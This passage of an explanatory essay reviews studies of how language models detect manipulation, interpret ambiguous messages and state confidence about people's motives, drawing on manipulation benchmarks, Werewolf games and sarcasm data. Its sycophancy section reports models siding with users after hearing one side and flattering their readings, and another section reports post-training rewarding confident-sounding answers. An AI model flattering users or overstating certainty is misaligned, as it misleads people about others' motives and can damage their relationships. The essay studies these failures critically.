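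MentalMAD, the system by Gao and colleagues, trains small models instead. A larger model first generates new dialogues by recombining pairs with the same label. It then writes explanations of the labels, along with deliberately wrong explanations and critiques of them. The small model trains on all of this material, then on yes-or-no verdicts alone in the last phase.

Gao and colleagues also collected ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos, for more realistic tests. The table compares MentalMAD with two large models that received only a prompt. The last three columns are derived from the published results.

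| System | Test dialogues | Accuracy | Manipulative ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Chat | MentalManip | 72.6% | 96% | 80% | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MentalManip | 74.6% | 92% | 64% | 1.43 |
| MentalMAD (Phi-3.5-Mini) | MentalManip | 76.8% | 86% | 44% | 1.94 |
| GPT-5 Chat | ReaMent | 70.9% | 94% | 85% | 1.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ReaMent | 62.7% | 71% | 57% | 1.25 |
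| MentalMAD (Phi-3.5-Mini) | ReaMent | 81.2% | 83% | 23% | 3.59 |

GPT-5 Chat was about 71% accurate on ReaMent, but it answered "manipulative" nearly every time, and a program that always gave that answer would have scored 70%. MentalMAD does better mostly because it makes fewer false accusations. If 5% of dialogues like ReaMent's were manipulative, a dialogue flagged by GPT-5 Chat would have about a 6% chance of being manipulative, and one flagged by MentalMAD about a 16% chance.

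The researchers picked many of the harmless dialogues because they looked suspicious, so the false-alarm rate on everyday messages could be lower than these tests suggest. As with lies, whether models tend to raise false alarms or miss manipulation also depends on the material. On LegalCon, a set of courtroom exchanges, GPT-5 Chat flagged only about 5% of the harmless exchanges but missed more than half of the manipulative ones. The models in the table date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on these datasets.

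Even a perfect score would only mean that a model agreed with the readers. Nobody asked the *Survivor* contestants or the people in the videos what they were trying to do, and film characters have no motives beyond what the script suggests. Screenwriters also want the audience to notice manipulation that a real manipulator would hide from the target. Gao and colleagues tested MentalMAD on MentalManip and ReaMent using only dialogues on which all three readers agreed. This excluded the dialogues where a model would most need to express doubt, including about a third of ReaMent.

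## What do models answer when asked what someone meant?

Most of the tests so far asked a model for a label or a rating. Someone who pastes a message into a chatbot instead gets a few conversational paragraphs, which can settle on one interpretation of what the sender meant without giving a label or a probability.

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about the use of AI between romantic partners. One Reddit user had asked ChatGPT what a partner's text probably meant and whether he was upset. Another person uploaded the whole chat history of her relationship, and the model told her that her boyfriend was the better communicator. Wang and Luppi searched for such accounts, so the collection can't show how common they are. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a rough idea. In a sample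 from March and April 2026, about 6% of conversations asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, which is about 7 in every 1,000 conversations. Not all of these ask what another person meant, and the figure leaves out people who ask that without wanting advice.

### One reading out of several

Yuan and colleagues use the term "interpretive closure" for turning a situation that allows several readings into one settled account. They wrote 24 short prompts about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships, and gave each to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. By their count, only 9 of the 72 answers (12.5%) kept the ambiguity open. The other 63 settled on one account in one or more of four ways.

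| Route to closure | Example | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the user's reading | A date laughed all evening but didn't mention meeting again. Gemini saw "a strong possibility" that she was interested. | 20 |
| Replacing it with another | A student suspected that a teacher had a low opinion of them. Claude said the student was "probably reading too much into it". | 9 |
| Advice that presupposes a reading | A friend hadn't repaid a debt, perhaps from forgetfulness. Gemini recommended a direct but gentle conversation. | 63 |
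| Hedging around a single conclusion | "It's possible she's a little hurt. Maybe she felt left out of the plan." | 63 |

The last example is an invented answer to "Fine. Do what you want." It has two hedges but only one reading.

The figure of nine depends on a strict criterion. An answer counted as open only if it acknowledged the uncertainty, avoided settling on one interpretation and gave no advice that assumed one. Only 29 answers (40%) took one of the first two routes in the table. The advice about the debt is a doubtful case of closure, because a gentle conversation makes sense whether the friend forgot the money or is avoiding the subject. A hedged answer that favours one interpretation can also be reasonable. If 70% of the people who send a certain message are hurt, "she's probably hurt" is calibrated.

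The published counts also don't fit together. The researchers found that all 24 of Gemini's answers and 23 of GPT-4o's gave advice that presupposed a reading, and that 22 of Claude's hedged around a single conclusion. At most three answers could then have done neither, but the study reports nine. One researcher did the coding, and the models date from March 2025. The study is decent evidence that conversational answers tended to favour one reading, but it doesn't establish how often they did or whether current models do the same.

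Half the prompts described the user's own situation and half described someone else's. Models extended the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 answers to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 answers to third-person ones. They replaced it in 3 answers to first-person prompts and 6 to third-person ones. The difference in extending came entirely from the prompts about teachers and friends, where models extended the reading in 7 answers to first-person prompts and none to third-person ones. For romance and work together, the counts were 6 and 7.

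The questions also differed. One first-person prompt ended "Am I overthinking this?", while a comparable third-person prompt asked what might be going on, which gives a model less of an interpretation to build on. Other experiments do suggest that the narrator affects the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that seven models were on average 13.6% more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, when a prompt attributed an opinion to "I" rather than "they". *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when the wording was first-person, and when the user made a statement rather than asked a question.

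### Asking again

Someone worried about a message may ask about it more than once. Fong and colleagues tested this with MentalLoom, their benchmark of 604 ambiguous encounters with four requests about each. In the first request, covered in an earlier section, eight models listed possible explanations for the other person's behaviour.

In the other three requests, the user asks what explains the behaviour, says a few sentences are enough, and sounds more troubled each time, but adds no information about the encounter. The table shows how certain the explanations were when the narrator hadn't mentioned depression or social anxiety.

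| The user's request | Possible | Likely | High certainty | Certainty-weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List as many explanations as you can | 94% | 2% | 5% | 3.8% |
| I keep replaying this; what explains it? | 54% | 45% | 2% | 16.4% |
| I still feel unsettled; what explains it? | 74% | 25% | 2% | 9.7% |
| I need a clear answer; what explains it? | 61% | 34% | 5% | 17.7% |

The score in the last column combines how certain an answer's explanations are with how friendly they are towards the narrator:

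score = (1/N) × Σ (v × c)

For each of the N explanations in an answer, v is 1 if the explanation is friendly towards the narrator, −1 if it is unfriendly and 0 if it is neutral. The weight c is 1/3 for a possible explanation, 2/3 for a likely one and 1 for one stated with high certainty. Suppose a model lists four possible explanations for "Fine. Do what you want.": one friendly, one unfriendly and two neutral. The friendly and unfriendly ones cancel out, so the score is 0. If the model answers only that the sender probably wanted to be generous, the score is 2/3, or 67%.

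The average score rose from 3.8% to 17.7% partly because the explanations became friendlier. The friendly share grew from 18% to 37%, and the unfriendly share fell from 10% to 6%. If every explanation had stayed merely possible, this change would have raised the score only to about 10%, and the rest of the increase came from greater certainty.

Fong and colleagues conclude that the answers became more certain with repeated questioning, although the user supplied no new evidence. But the turn-by-turn figures suggest that repetition wasn't the main cause. The average weight c rose from 0.37 to 0.49 at the second request, when the user asked for an explanation instead of a list. It was no higher after the next two requests, at 0.43 and 0.48.

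Repetition mattered more for some models. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated a larger share of its explanations with high certainty at every request, rising from 2% to 18%, and from under 1% to 27% if the user had mentioned social anxiety. Fong and colleagues also report that the final request drew more certain answers at the end of the conversation than at the start of a new one. This comparison is better evidence that the conversation had an effect than the difference between the first and last turns, because the model is answering the same words both times.

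The answers also changed with the user's mood. The share of unfriendly explanations rose from 6% to 12% when the user still felt unsettled, then halved when the user asked for a clear answer. The evidence about the encounter cannot explain this change.

### What the prompt asks for

Yuan and colleagues found closure in nearly nine answers out of ten, while under 5% of the first explanations in MentalLoom used high-certainty wording. These results may not really conflict, because MentalLoom's first prompt asked for as many distinct explanations as possible, and a model that followed it could hardly settle on one. The scoring rules also increase the difference, because they count "She was distracted" as high certainty when it stands alone but as merely possible in a list of possibilities.

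When the user asked what explained the behaviour, high-certainty wording became even rarer, while "likely" explanations rose from 2% to 45%. As in the study by Yuan and colleagues, models often favoured one explanation without claiming to be sure of it.

The wording of a request therefore has a large effect on how settled the answer sounds. A user who asks for several explanations will usually get several, in tentative language. But a list can be uninformative in its own way. If it says that the sender of "Fine. Do what you want." might have been getting off a bus or might want to punish the reader, it presents both as possible and doesn't say which is more likely. (The next section looks at whether models can attach accurate numbers to such explanations.)

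Prompts can also change how much a model reads into someone's wording. In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, Mühlenbernd (2026) compared three models with 371 people who had judged speakers by how precisely they gave a number. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen and an insurance agent asks what it cost. Jamie answers either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, a friend who might buy a bicycle asks instead. People rated precise speakers as more competent, especially when the situation called for precision, as it does with an insurance agent.

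The human ratings showed ten such effects. All three models got the direction of every effect right but were less accurate about the size. Mühlenbernd measured this by dividing the size of each effect in the model's ratings by its size in people's ratings, so a perfect match is 1. If precision raises people's ratings of competence by half a point and a model's by one and a half, the ratio is 3, which is 2 away from a perfect match. The table gives the average distance from 1 over the ten effects, so lower is better.

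| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same instructions as people got | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| With an example that weighs a different wording | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Consider several reasons for the wording | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both additions | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The prompt in the third row told models to think of two or three plausible reasons for the speaker's wording, and to "avoid assuming a single motive or level of knowledge". This prompt greatly reduced the exaggeration in Claude and Gemini. The example about a different wording made both worse, perhaps because it drew attention to the contrast between "$500" and "about $500" without suggesting innocent reasons for it.

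It isn't clear that thinking of several motives is what helped. The same prompt asked for a "balanced" evaluation, which alone may have moved extreme ratings towards the middle. That would also explain why GPT-4o mini, which exaggerated less to begin with, didn't improve. The study also measured traits such as competence rather than motives, and compared models with the average reader, not with the truth about Jamie. Still, a model could make the same kind of mistake with "Fine. Do what you want." by correctly taking the curt wording as a hint of annoyance but treating it as much stronger evidence than it is.

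### Is closure flattery?

Models may settle on one reading because the user wants to hear it. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in Claude's conversations and found it in 25% of those about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Sometimes Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Sometimes it helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

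Anthropic points out that users push back more often in relationship conversations (21% of them) and that sycophancy is twice as common when they do (18% against 9%). But at those rates, only about 11% of relationship conversations would be sycophantic, so most of the difference must have another cause, plausibly one-sided accounts. When Anthropic had models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

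In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the user behind a request for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. When the researchers shifted the internal states of Llama models in the direction associated with a user who wants emotional support, the models' answers became more validating.

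Cheng and colleagues argue that models misjudge what people want from them. For a set of Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, participants expected reassurance or emotional support 68% of the time when judging what the writer wanted from other people, but 54% of the time when they imagined asking an AI. The difference is real, but 54% is still a majority, so a model that expects users to want support is often right. Some users don't want agreement, though. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) didn't want a chatbot to conclude "you are right, and they are wrong".

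Flattery can't be the whole explanation, though. In Yuan and colleagues' study, models gave advice that assumed a particular reading in 32 of 36 answers about the user's own situation and 31 of 36 about someone else's. Nine answers contradicted the narrator's reading, but a contradiction can also flatter, since a student who fears that a teacher thinks poorly of them would be glad to hear otherwise. Still, whether the situation was the user's own seems to have affected which reading the models chose more than whether they chose one. This fits a general habit of giving complete answers, with flattery influencing which answer the user gets.

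Telling a model not to flatter may change its verdict without making it less sure. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in cases where the user was one of two parties. Qwen2.5-7B still sided overwhelmingly with the user, while GPT-4.1 became biased against the user.

### A definite answer for someone in distress

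Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a coherent account and a next step can feel supportive. Seven explanations for a five-word message may not help someone lying awake over it. One user in Wang and Luppi's collection said talking a message over with ChatGPT helped them settle down before answering, and a calmer person may well write a kinder reply.

Some treatments for anxiety rely on definite, benign interpretations. *Behavioral engagement patterns and psychosocial outcomes in web-based interpretation bias training* describes a training in which people read short scenarios and complete the word that resolves each one. In one scenario, a neighbour doesn't answer a greeting, and the word is "distracted". The scenarios end well 90% of the time.

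The benefits of this training seem modest. *Changes in Learning From Social Feedback After Web-Based Interpretation Bias Modification* reports that it can reduce biased interpretation and, to a lesser extent, symptoms of social anxiety, but that the evidence is mixed. In *Multi-session CBM-I for social anxiety*, a randomised trial with 88 participants, fear of negative evaluation fell only in the group that practised positive endings. The main anxiety score fell in both groups, with no difference between them. The training also builds a habit through invented scenarios, which is different from telling someone what a real neighbour was thinking.

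Reassurance can also make a worry worse. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes a loop in which reassurance briefly relieves anxiety but strengthens the obsession behind it. The paper argues that a fast, patient and agreeable chatbot easily becomes part of this loop, though nobody has yet tested the treatments it proposes. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman with anxiety and depression who increasingly relied on ChatGPT to interpret social interactions, among other things, and grew uncomfortable interpreting them by herself. A single case can't show that the chatbot caused this.

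Users' reports aren't enough to show whether the answers help them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, found that those with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients and more often found them helpful in a crisis. Feeling helped is not a clear sign of therapeutic value, according to the study. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and rated its answers higher, but were less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed with it. The chatbot's answers also mentioned the other person less often.

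A comforting answer can still be calibrated. The friends in Pollmann and Roos's study nearly always meant their replies kindly, so "she probably didn't mean anything by it" may also be the best estimate. A model can also give definite advice about what to do next while staying unsure what the sender meant, as a later section discusses. But if the user asks a fourth time without remembering anything new about the conversation, the model has no reason to sound surer than it did the first time.

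## Does a model's stated confidence track its accuracy about people?

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives when a user asks how likely an interpretation is, such as a 70% chance that the sender of "Fine. Do what you want." meant to be hurtful. Testing whether these probabilities are calibrated requires a record of each sender's motive, and ordinary messages rarely come with one.

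### Games with hidden roles

Some party games do come with such a record. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a villager to kill, and each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win by expelling every werewolf, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them.

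In Werewolf, a hidden-role game, players write short messages, the werewolves have a motive to deceive, and the end of the game reveals who they were. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games, six of them with hidden roles. In most of those six, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for their hidden opponents.

The evidence is still indirect because the players in these studies are language models, not people. A role also sets a player's motive for a whole game, so a werewolf can tell the truth in any particular message.

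*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) reports the most encouraging calibration figures. The same model ran all ten players in each game: six villagers, a doctor who sided with them, two werewolves, and a Jester, who won only if the others voted to expel him. After every public statement, the speaker privately labelled it deceptive or honest, and the other players did the same and gave their confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows how often a player's judgment of "deceptive" matched the speaker's label.

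| Confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 24% of 193 | 33% of 46 | 39% of 435 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 53% of 578 | 50% of 1,778 | 62% of 3,767 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 97% of 782 | 90% of 2,282 | 94% of 1,276 |
| 0.95 and above | 100% of 911 | 99% of 725 | no cases |

When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek were at least 95% confident, they were right at least 99% of the time, and Mittal concludes that verdicts this confident can be treated as true. But when they were 70% to 85% confident, they were right only about half the time, and less often below that. All three models were overconfident when they were only fairly sure.

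The game itself also explains some of the accuracy in the top row. Werewolves and Jesters labelled at least 82% of their statements deceptive and villagers at most 7%, so recognising a deceptive statement was nearly the same as recognising a role. The speaker and the judges were the same model, which may have helped them agree. Werewolves also knew who their teammate was, but this can't explain most of the correct verdicts, because at the start of the game only one of the nine players judging a werewolf was the other werewolf.

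Deceit was also common in GPT-4.1's games, where speakers labeled about a third of their own statements deceptive. If only 5% of statements were deceptive and the evidence were equally strong, the verdicts in GPT-4.1's 0.85 to 0.95 row would be right about three-quarters of the time instead of 97%.

Knowing that someone is deceiving others also doesn't reveal why. A werewolf lies to look innocent, while a Jester lies to look guilty. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts of 54 finished games and named each player's role, it identified villagers 84% of the time but Jesters only 25% of the time, no better than chance with four roles. The prompt told Jesters to act like bad werewolves, so the transcripts may not have revealed who the Jesters were. This is the study's closest test of motive attribution, but the study doesn't report the model's confidence.

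### Confidently wrong about a hidden piece

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, found far worse calibration in a game with hidden information but no messages. The game is a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The model played against a simple chess program. On every turn, it saw the board and its own earlier moves, then chose a move and gave probabilities for which of the opponent's pieces was royal.

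Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the main model in the study, captured 62 pieces that it had considered more likely than not to be royal, and was right once. Over all its captures in the first batch of games, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. Other models did better, but on very few cases: GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 (4 of 10 with a higher output limit), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

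Part of the problem may be the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, gave it the worst Brier score, 0.367, and Claude Opus 4.6 the best, 0.103. Captures are also a biased sample, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal. But the model's probabilities were also worse than an even spread when measured on all turns after royal status could have moved.

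The hidden piece was also nearly impossible to guess. No method Joshi tried reliably beat an even spread of probabilities against this opponent, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. This difficulty explains the model's low accuracy but makes its confidence even less justified, since a calibrated player with no useful evidence would have spread its probabilities widely.

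| | Mittal | Joshi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model judged | whether a statement was deceptive | which piece was secretly royal |
| What it knew | the discussion, its own role and, if a werewolf, its teammate | the board and its own moves |
| Source of the true answer | the speaker's own label | the game's log |
| Confident cases | 911 and 725 (at least 95% sure) | 62, and 8 to 24 in the other setups (over 50% sure) |

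The results are compatible, since in both studies the models were overconfident when the evidence was weak. Mittal's games were full of clues and Joshi's had almost none, which may explain why the results differ, but the studies also used different models and tasks. Mittal's large counts also overstate the amount of evidence, because they come from 20 games per model in which several players judged each statement. A text with few clues will often resemble Joshi's game more than Mittal's.

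### Believing the accuser

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Werewolf, to study how a model's beliefs change when one player accuses another. The researchers collected 1,224 messages from 200 games, each expressing one player's suspicion or accusation that another was on the werewolves' side. They gave 40 open-weight model configurations the view of a player on the villagers' side who didn't know who the werewolves were. Each configuration rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then read the message and reported how much its beliefs had changed.

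In the table, a plus sign means more suspicion.

| Earlier view of the accuser | Accuser's real side | Change towards the accused | Change towards the accuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trusted | villagers | +0.94 | −0.51 |
| trusted | werewolves | +0.96 | −0.52 |
| distrusted | villagers | +0.33 | −0.56 |
| distrusted | werewolves | +0.14 | −0.14 |

The models believed trusted accusers equally, whichever side the accuser was on. Yang and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but a villager can't see which trusted players are werewolves. The study doesn't report how often trusted accusers are right, so we can't tell whether a change of almost a point is too large.

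Becoming less suspicious of someone because they accused somebody else is harder to justify. Werewolves gain from accusing villagers, so an accusation should be weak evidence of innocence at best. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better when they already distrusted the accuser. When a werewolf they distrusted accused someone, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47).

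The study measures changes in ratings on a seven-point scale, not probabilities, so it can't show whether the models were calibrated. It also gave each model its own earlier rating, which may have anchored the next one, and it did not test the leading closed models. But a user who asks a chatbot whether a friend is manipulating them is also making an accusation, and the chatbot usually has no reason to distrust the user.

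### What a model represents and what it reports

A model's stated confidence can also leave out information the model has. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared the answers of three open models with probes of their internal states. One of its three games was The Chameleon, in which every player gives a one-word clue to a secret word, but one player doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

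The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts tested, including who the chameleon was. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the internal states.

The researchers trained the probes on the true answers, so a probe may extract information that the model never uses. The probe results therefore don't mean that a model has the answer and withholds it. Training similar probes for hostile motives would require many messages whose senders had reported their motives.

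The researchers also measured how closely each change in a model's beliefs followed Bayes' rule. For the internal beliefs, the correlation between actual and ideal changes fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn in The Chameleon and in a poker game. In a third game, Llama 3.1 70B at first changed its beliefs by about the right amount, but later changed them too little. A model could begin a long conversation with a reasonable view of someone and then give too little weight to new evidence.

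### Guessing an author's age

The games have clear answers but no human authors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used real writing by people, though it tested guesses about age and gender, not motive. Three students had answered an extra-credit question on a biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old man wrote a formal, hedged answer, a 28-year-old woman listed her home and possessions, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Six models matched the texts to the three writers and gave their confidence in each match.

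Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The first two columns come from the plainest version of the task, and the correlations combine four versions.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
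| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The three least accurate models did about as well as guessing, or worse, yet their average confidence ranged from 73% to 88%. If DeepSeek had stated 88% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.60. Stating one third every time would have given it a better score, 0.19.

In five of the six models, higher confidence did not mean an answer was more likely to be right. Two showed almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy, and three were more confident when they were wrong. Claude showed a positive but very weak correlation and was underconfident on average. GPT-5.6's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

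Lee used only three texts, all chosen to defy stereotypes. The correlations therefore depend heavily on which of the three each model misread, and the accuracy figures don't show how often models misjudge writers in general. Lee also didn't test people, who might have made the same mistakes.

Age is a stable fact that someone can record, while a motive can change from one message to the next. But judging either from a short text means inferring it from style, which also depends on the occasion. The 17-year-old was writing for a teacher, and the sender of "Fine. Do what you want." might be getting off a bus. When Lee reminded the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, though the three weakest models didn't improve. More context can also mislead a model. Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when it was told that the texts came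 from a community-college biology final.

A good explanation wasn't a sign of good judgement either. After learning the true answers, DeepSeek mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. But on the plain task, it was the least accurate and most confident of the six.

### Three ways to measure confidence

A researcher can get a model's confidence in several ways:

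- Ask for a number, or for a phrase from a scale such as "very low" to "very high".
- Read the token probabilities, which the model computes for each possible next piece of text. One common method shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "true".
- Ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting its answers often gives a different probability from the confidence it states. In Lee's study, DeepSeek attributed the 17-year-old's text to the 28-year-old woman in 25 of 42 sessions, to the 45-year-old man in 13 and to the right person in 4. Counting would therefore give the woman a probability of 60%, but DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 88% over the three texts. Counting would give the right person only about 10%, because repeating a question doesn't remove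 an error that the model makes nearly every time.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the first two methods on factual multiple-choice questions. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

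ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, that group's gap is 0.2. The researchers asked for the models' confidence in all four options of each question, including the three wrong ones.

| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
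| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Token probabilities did best for these three models, but they can vary with the prompt even when the answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt, which shifted the gap between stated confidence and token probability by about as much as the size of the gap itself. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the way the question was asked.

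### Why models are overconfident

Much of the overconfidence comes from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. Average calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points in total.

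One likely cause is the reward that models receive during this stage. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that these reward models tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which teaches the assistant to sound sure. (A later section discusses training that tries to reverse this.)

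Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In the main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence in the model's "own" answer was 16 percentage points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points higher when stated as a percentage and 27 points higher on the verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

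The models' probabilities also added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the four options could be right. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Someone could check motives the same way by asking separately how likely it is that the sender mainly wanted to hurt, to joke or to end the conversation. If the answers add up to 180%, at least one is too high.

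The researchers suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence, which improved calibration in nearly all their tests. But they tested only questions with objective answers. On questions about motives, the change could worsen calibration. If the user's message says "I think she meant to hurt me", the model may agree because the user seems to believe it.

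## Whose judgement should a model's confidence match?

Whether a model is overconfident about motives depends on what counts as the right answer. For a message like "Fine. Do what you want.", the answer could come from the sender's own report, a majority vote of readers, the full spread of readers' judgements, or what the sender does later. A model calibrated to one of these can be badly miscalibrated to another.

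Suppose 80% of readers call a certain type of message hostile, but only 30% of the people who send it mean it that way. The table gives the expected Brier scores (lower is better) for three models, each of which gives every such message the same probability of being hostile.

| Model's answer | Against the majority vote | Against a randomly chosen reader | Against the author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
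| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Each answer is the best one for a different target. The model that answers 0.8 is perfectly calibrated to readers, but it scores 0.46 against authors, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. The best possible score is 0.21, and the model's excess over that, also 0.25, is the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.3.

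### Four possible targets

If the question is whether the sender meant to hurt, the sender's report is the obvious target, because the sender has evidence that no reader has. But senders can lie. If 30 of 100 senders meant to hurt and a third of those deny it, the reports will put the rate at 20%, and so will a model calibrated to them. The problem is worst for deceit and manipulation, where people with bad motives have the most reason to hide them. (The DEFABEL researchers avoided part of it by asking people what they believed before asking them to argue against it.)

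Honest senders can also be wrong about themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what caused their behaviour and offer a plausible theory instead. In one study they describe, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. If senders explain themselves with the same theories that readers use, their reports may be no more accurate than readers' guesses.

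This objection is weaker against reports of motives than against reports of causes. The position of the stockings was a cause of the choice, but it wasn't anyone's reason for choosing. Similarly, a sender may have no idea why a message came out curt but still know that they meant it as a joke. Mixed motives are harder to report, because a sender who wanted both to give permission and to hurt the recipient a little may remember only wanting to give permission.

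A majority vote of readers is easy to collect, and it cancels out individual mistakes. If five readers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But readers who see only a short text lack the same facts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more readers makes the vote more stable without making it more accurate. The observers who overestimated outrage in political tweets shared an error of this kind.

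The spread of readers' judgements keeps information that a majority vote loses, such as whether readers split 51 to 49 or all agreed. Someone who wants to know how a message will come across needs that spread. As evidence about the author, though, the spread is affected by the errors readers share, just as the vote is.

Later conduct is evidence of motive that doesn't depend on anyone's word. If the "colleague" who urgently needed bank details empties the account, the motive is fairly clear. But conduct can also reflect what happened after the message was sent. Someone who meant to hurt may regret it by the evening and apologise, or the reply may provoke hostility in someone who meant no harm. The model can also cause the conduct that seems to prove it right. If a chatbot tells a user that a friend is angry, the user may answer coldly and start a row.

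### Intended and perceived sarcasm

The best evidence on how far authors and readers disagree is about sarcasm, which depends at least partly on what the author meant. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. They had to explain why the first was sarcastic and rewrite it without sarcasm. Three readers then judged each tweet in a test set, and the majority decided the readers' label.

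| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic weren't meant that way. These errors mostly cancel out in the totals, with authors calling 19% of the tweets sarcastic and readers 24%. A model that predicted the readers' vote perfectly, with complete confidence, would be right about the author's intent only 55% of the time when it answered "sarcastic". The vote was still useful evidence, because readers were about 5.2 times as likely to label a tweet sarcastic when its author meant it that way as when the author didn't.

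Some of the sarcasm depends on facts outsiders can't know. One tweet thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. Its author explained that the writer had accused them of lying about having a flight to catch.

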